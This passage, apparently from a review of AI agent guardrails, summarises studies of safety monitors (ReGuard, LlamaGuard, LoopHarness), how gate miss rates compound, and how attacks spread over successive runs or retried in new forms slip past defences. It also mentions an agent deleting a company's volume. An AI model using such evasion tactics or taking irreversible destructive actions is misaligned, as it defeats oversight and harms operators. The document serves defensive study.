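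The untrained models made opposite errors as monitors. GPT-5 approved 2% of safe actions and rejected 92% of unsafe ones, while Llama 3.1 70B approved 95% of safe actions and rejected 5% of unsafe ones.

ReGuard's monitor had a serious weakness too. It approved 99% of the actions after which its fallback policy could keep the car safe, but it also approved 44% of those after which the fallback would fail. These errors occurred because the monitor treated the fallback as if it were as good as the best possible driver. Its value function was fairly accurate about what such a driver could do, since it agreed almost perfectly with the full-state filter on whether a safe action existed.

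#### Why blocking had the fewest failures

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to correct the driving of three other language models of increasing size. They compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail that only blocks, retrained to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate crash. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but the models succeeded no more often than without a guardrail. Whenever LlamaGuard detected danger, it ended the simulation before the car crashed, whereas a real car would have kept moving.

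ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models, though it was trained with only the smallest. Pandya and colleagues also tried giving LlamaGuard different fallback policies, including the one that reached the goal in 81.9% of runs by itself. This barely helped, because LlamaGuard intervened too late.

A good fallback policy is useful only if the monitor looks far enough ahead to switch to it in time. For example, the car approaching a wall at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop. If it makes a decision every tenth of a second, a monitor that checks only the next step for a crash won't detect one until the wall is about 2 m away, when even a perfect fallback policy would fail.

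#### Shopping and giving advice

In the shopping test, an agent had to bring the total in an online cart below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. Suppose the cart contains items costing $40, $30, $30, $25, $25, $15, $15 and $15. Removing the five most expensive leaves $45. If the agent removes a $15 item first, the total falls, which looks like progress, but removing the four most expensive items next still leaves $55. A check on the first removal alone would miss that it made failure unavoidable.

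ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o, an older general model, also succeeded with seven without ReGuard's training, and three small Llama models succeeded with four or five. With only eight carts, these results are weak evidence that the training helped.

In the last test, the ReGuard filter advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. When ReGuard intervened only if the driver's intended action looked unsafe, successful drives rose from 44.9% to 64.2% and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who followed advice only if it sounded urgent, success rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and ReGuard learned to emphasise the danger and put its instruction in capitals. However, the researchers gave ReGuard the correct action each time, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver, not how well it could identify the correct action. It also intervened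 in 62% to 72% of steps, which a human driver might not tolerate.

ReGuard needs a simulator that predicts outcomes reliably, and it learns one fixed specification. Such a simulator is easy to build for a car among obstacles. To protect a company like PocketOS, the simulator would have to reproduce the company's access tokens and backups, as well as the hosting provider's deletion rules. If it wrongly modeled the backups as stored separately from the volume, the value function would rate deleting the volume as recoverable.

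### How small error rates add up

A gate's misses add up over many decisions, as the warehouse robot's small risks did over many trips. If the gate misses each harmful action independently with probability m, the chance that at least one of n harmful actions gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If a gate misses 1% of harmful actions and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured, the chance passes 50% after four harmful actions.

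Here n counts only the harmful actions that the agent attempts, which may be rare. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the gate misses 17% of these, one harmful action gets through for about every 59,000 actions. This might never happen to a single developer, but a company whose agents take a million actions a day would have about 17 harmful actions get through each day.

Real errors are rarely independent. A gate that overlooks one kind of action will probably overlook it every time. At the extreme, if each company faces 100 harmful actions, a gate with a 1% miss rate might miss all of them at one company in a hundred and none at the others. The average is still one miss per company, but all the damage falls on that one company. Human approvers also become more likely to err as requests accumulate, as the study of testers found.

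If an agent responds to a block by trying the same harmful action in another form, the gate has another chance to miss it. With a 17% miss rate and independent errors, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. This is one reason to have a person take over after a set number of blocks.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, study agents that work through successive runs without supervision. By the same formula, a defence that is 95% effective in each run has a 51% chance of failing at least once in 14 runs. Their main concern, which does not assume that failures in different runs are independent, is that most defences reset their record of suspicious events after each run, while the agent's memory and the effects of its actions remain. An attacker can therefore spread a harmful plan over several runs that each look normal, as in the bank transfer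 example in the first section.

Wu and colleagues prove that if everything a monitor can observe within a run is equally likely with and without an attack, the monitor will raise the alarm equally often in both cases, however good its judgement. To tell the cases apart, it needs information from outside those observations, such as a record of where each task came from and which requests the system has already rejected.

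A risk score that slowly fades is not enough either. Suppose an attack raises the score to 0.8, the score falls by 20% after each run, and the gate blocks risky work while the score is 0.3 or higher. After five quiet runs, the score is 0.26 and the attacker can try again, a wait that stays the same however long the agent operates.

Wu and colleagues' system, *LoopHarness*, stops the score from fading once the agent or its inputs have broken a definite rule, for example by presenting untrusted text as an approved policy. It also keeps a running count of risky irreversible actions. They prove that the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions stays within a limit that does not grow with the number of runs, provided that every such action passes through the system and that its final reviewer detects violations with at least some minimum probability.

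In tests, LoopHarness reduced the success rate of attacks on the information kept between runs to 0.1%, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% for other defences. Agents still completed 96.9% of their target tasks when there was no attack. The attacks targeted the weakness that LoopHarness addresses, so its advantage would probably be smaller for harmful actions that fit within a single run.

LoopHarness evaluates each action based on what has already happened, not on what will still be possible afterwards. If the PocketOS agent had deleted the volume on its first run, there would have been no earlier violations on record. A limit on the number of irreversible actions would not have helped much either, because deleting the volume took only one.
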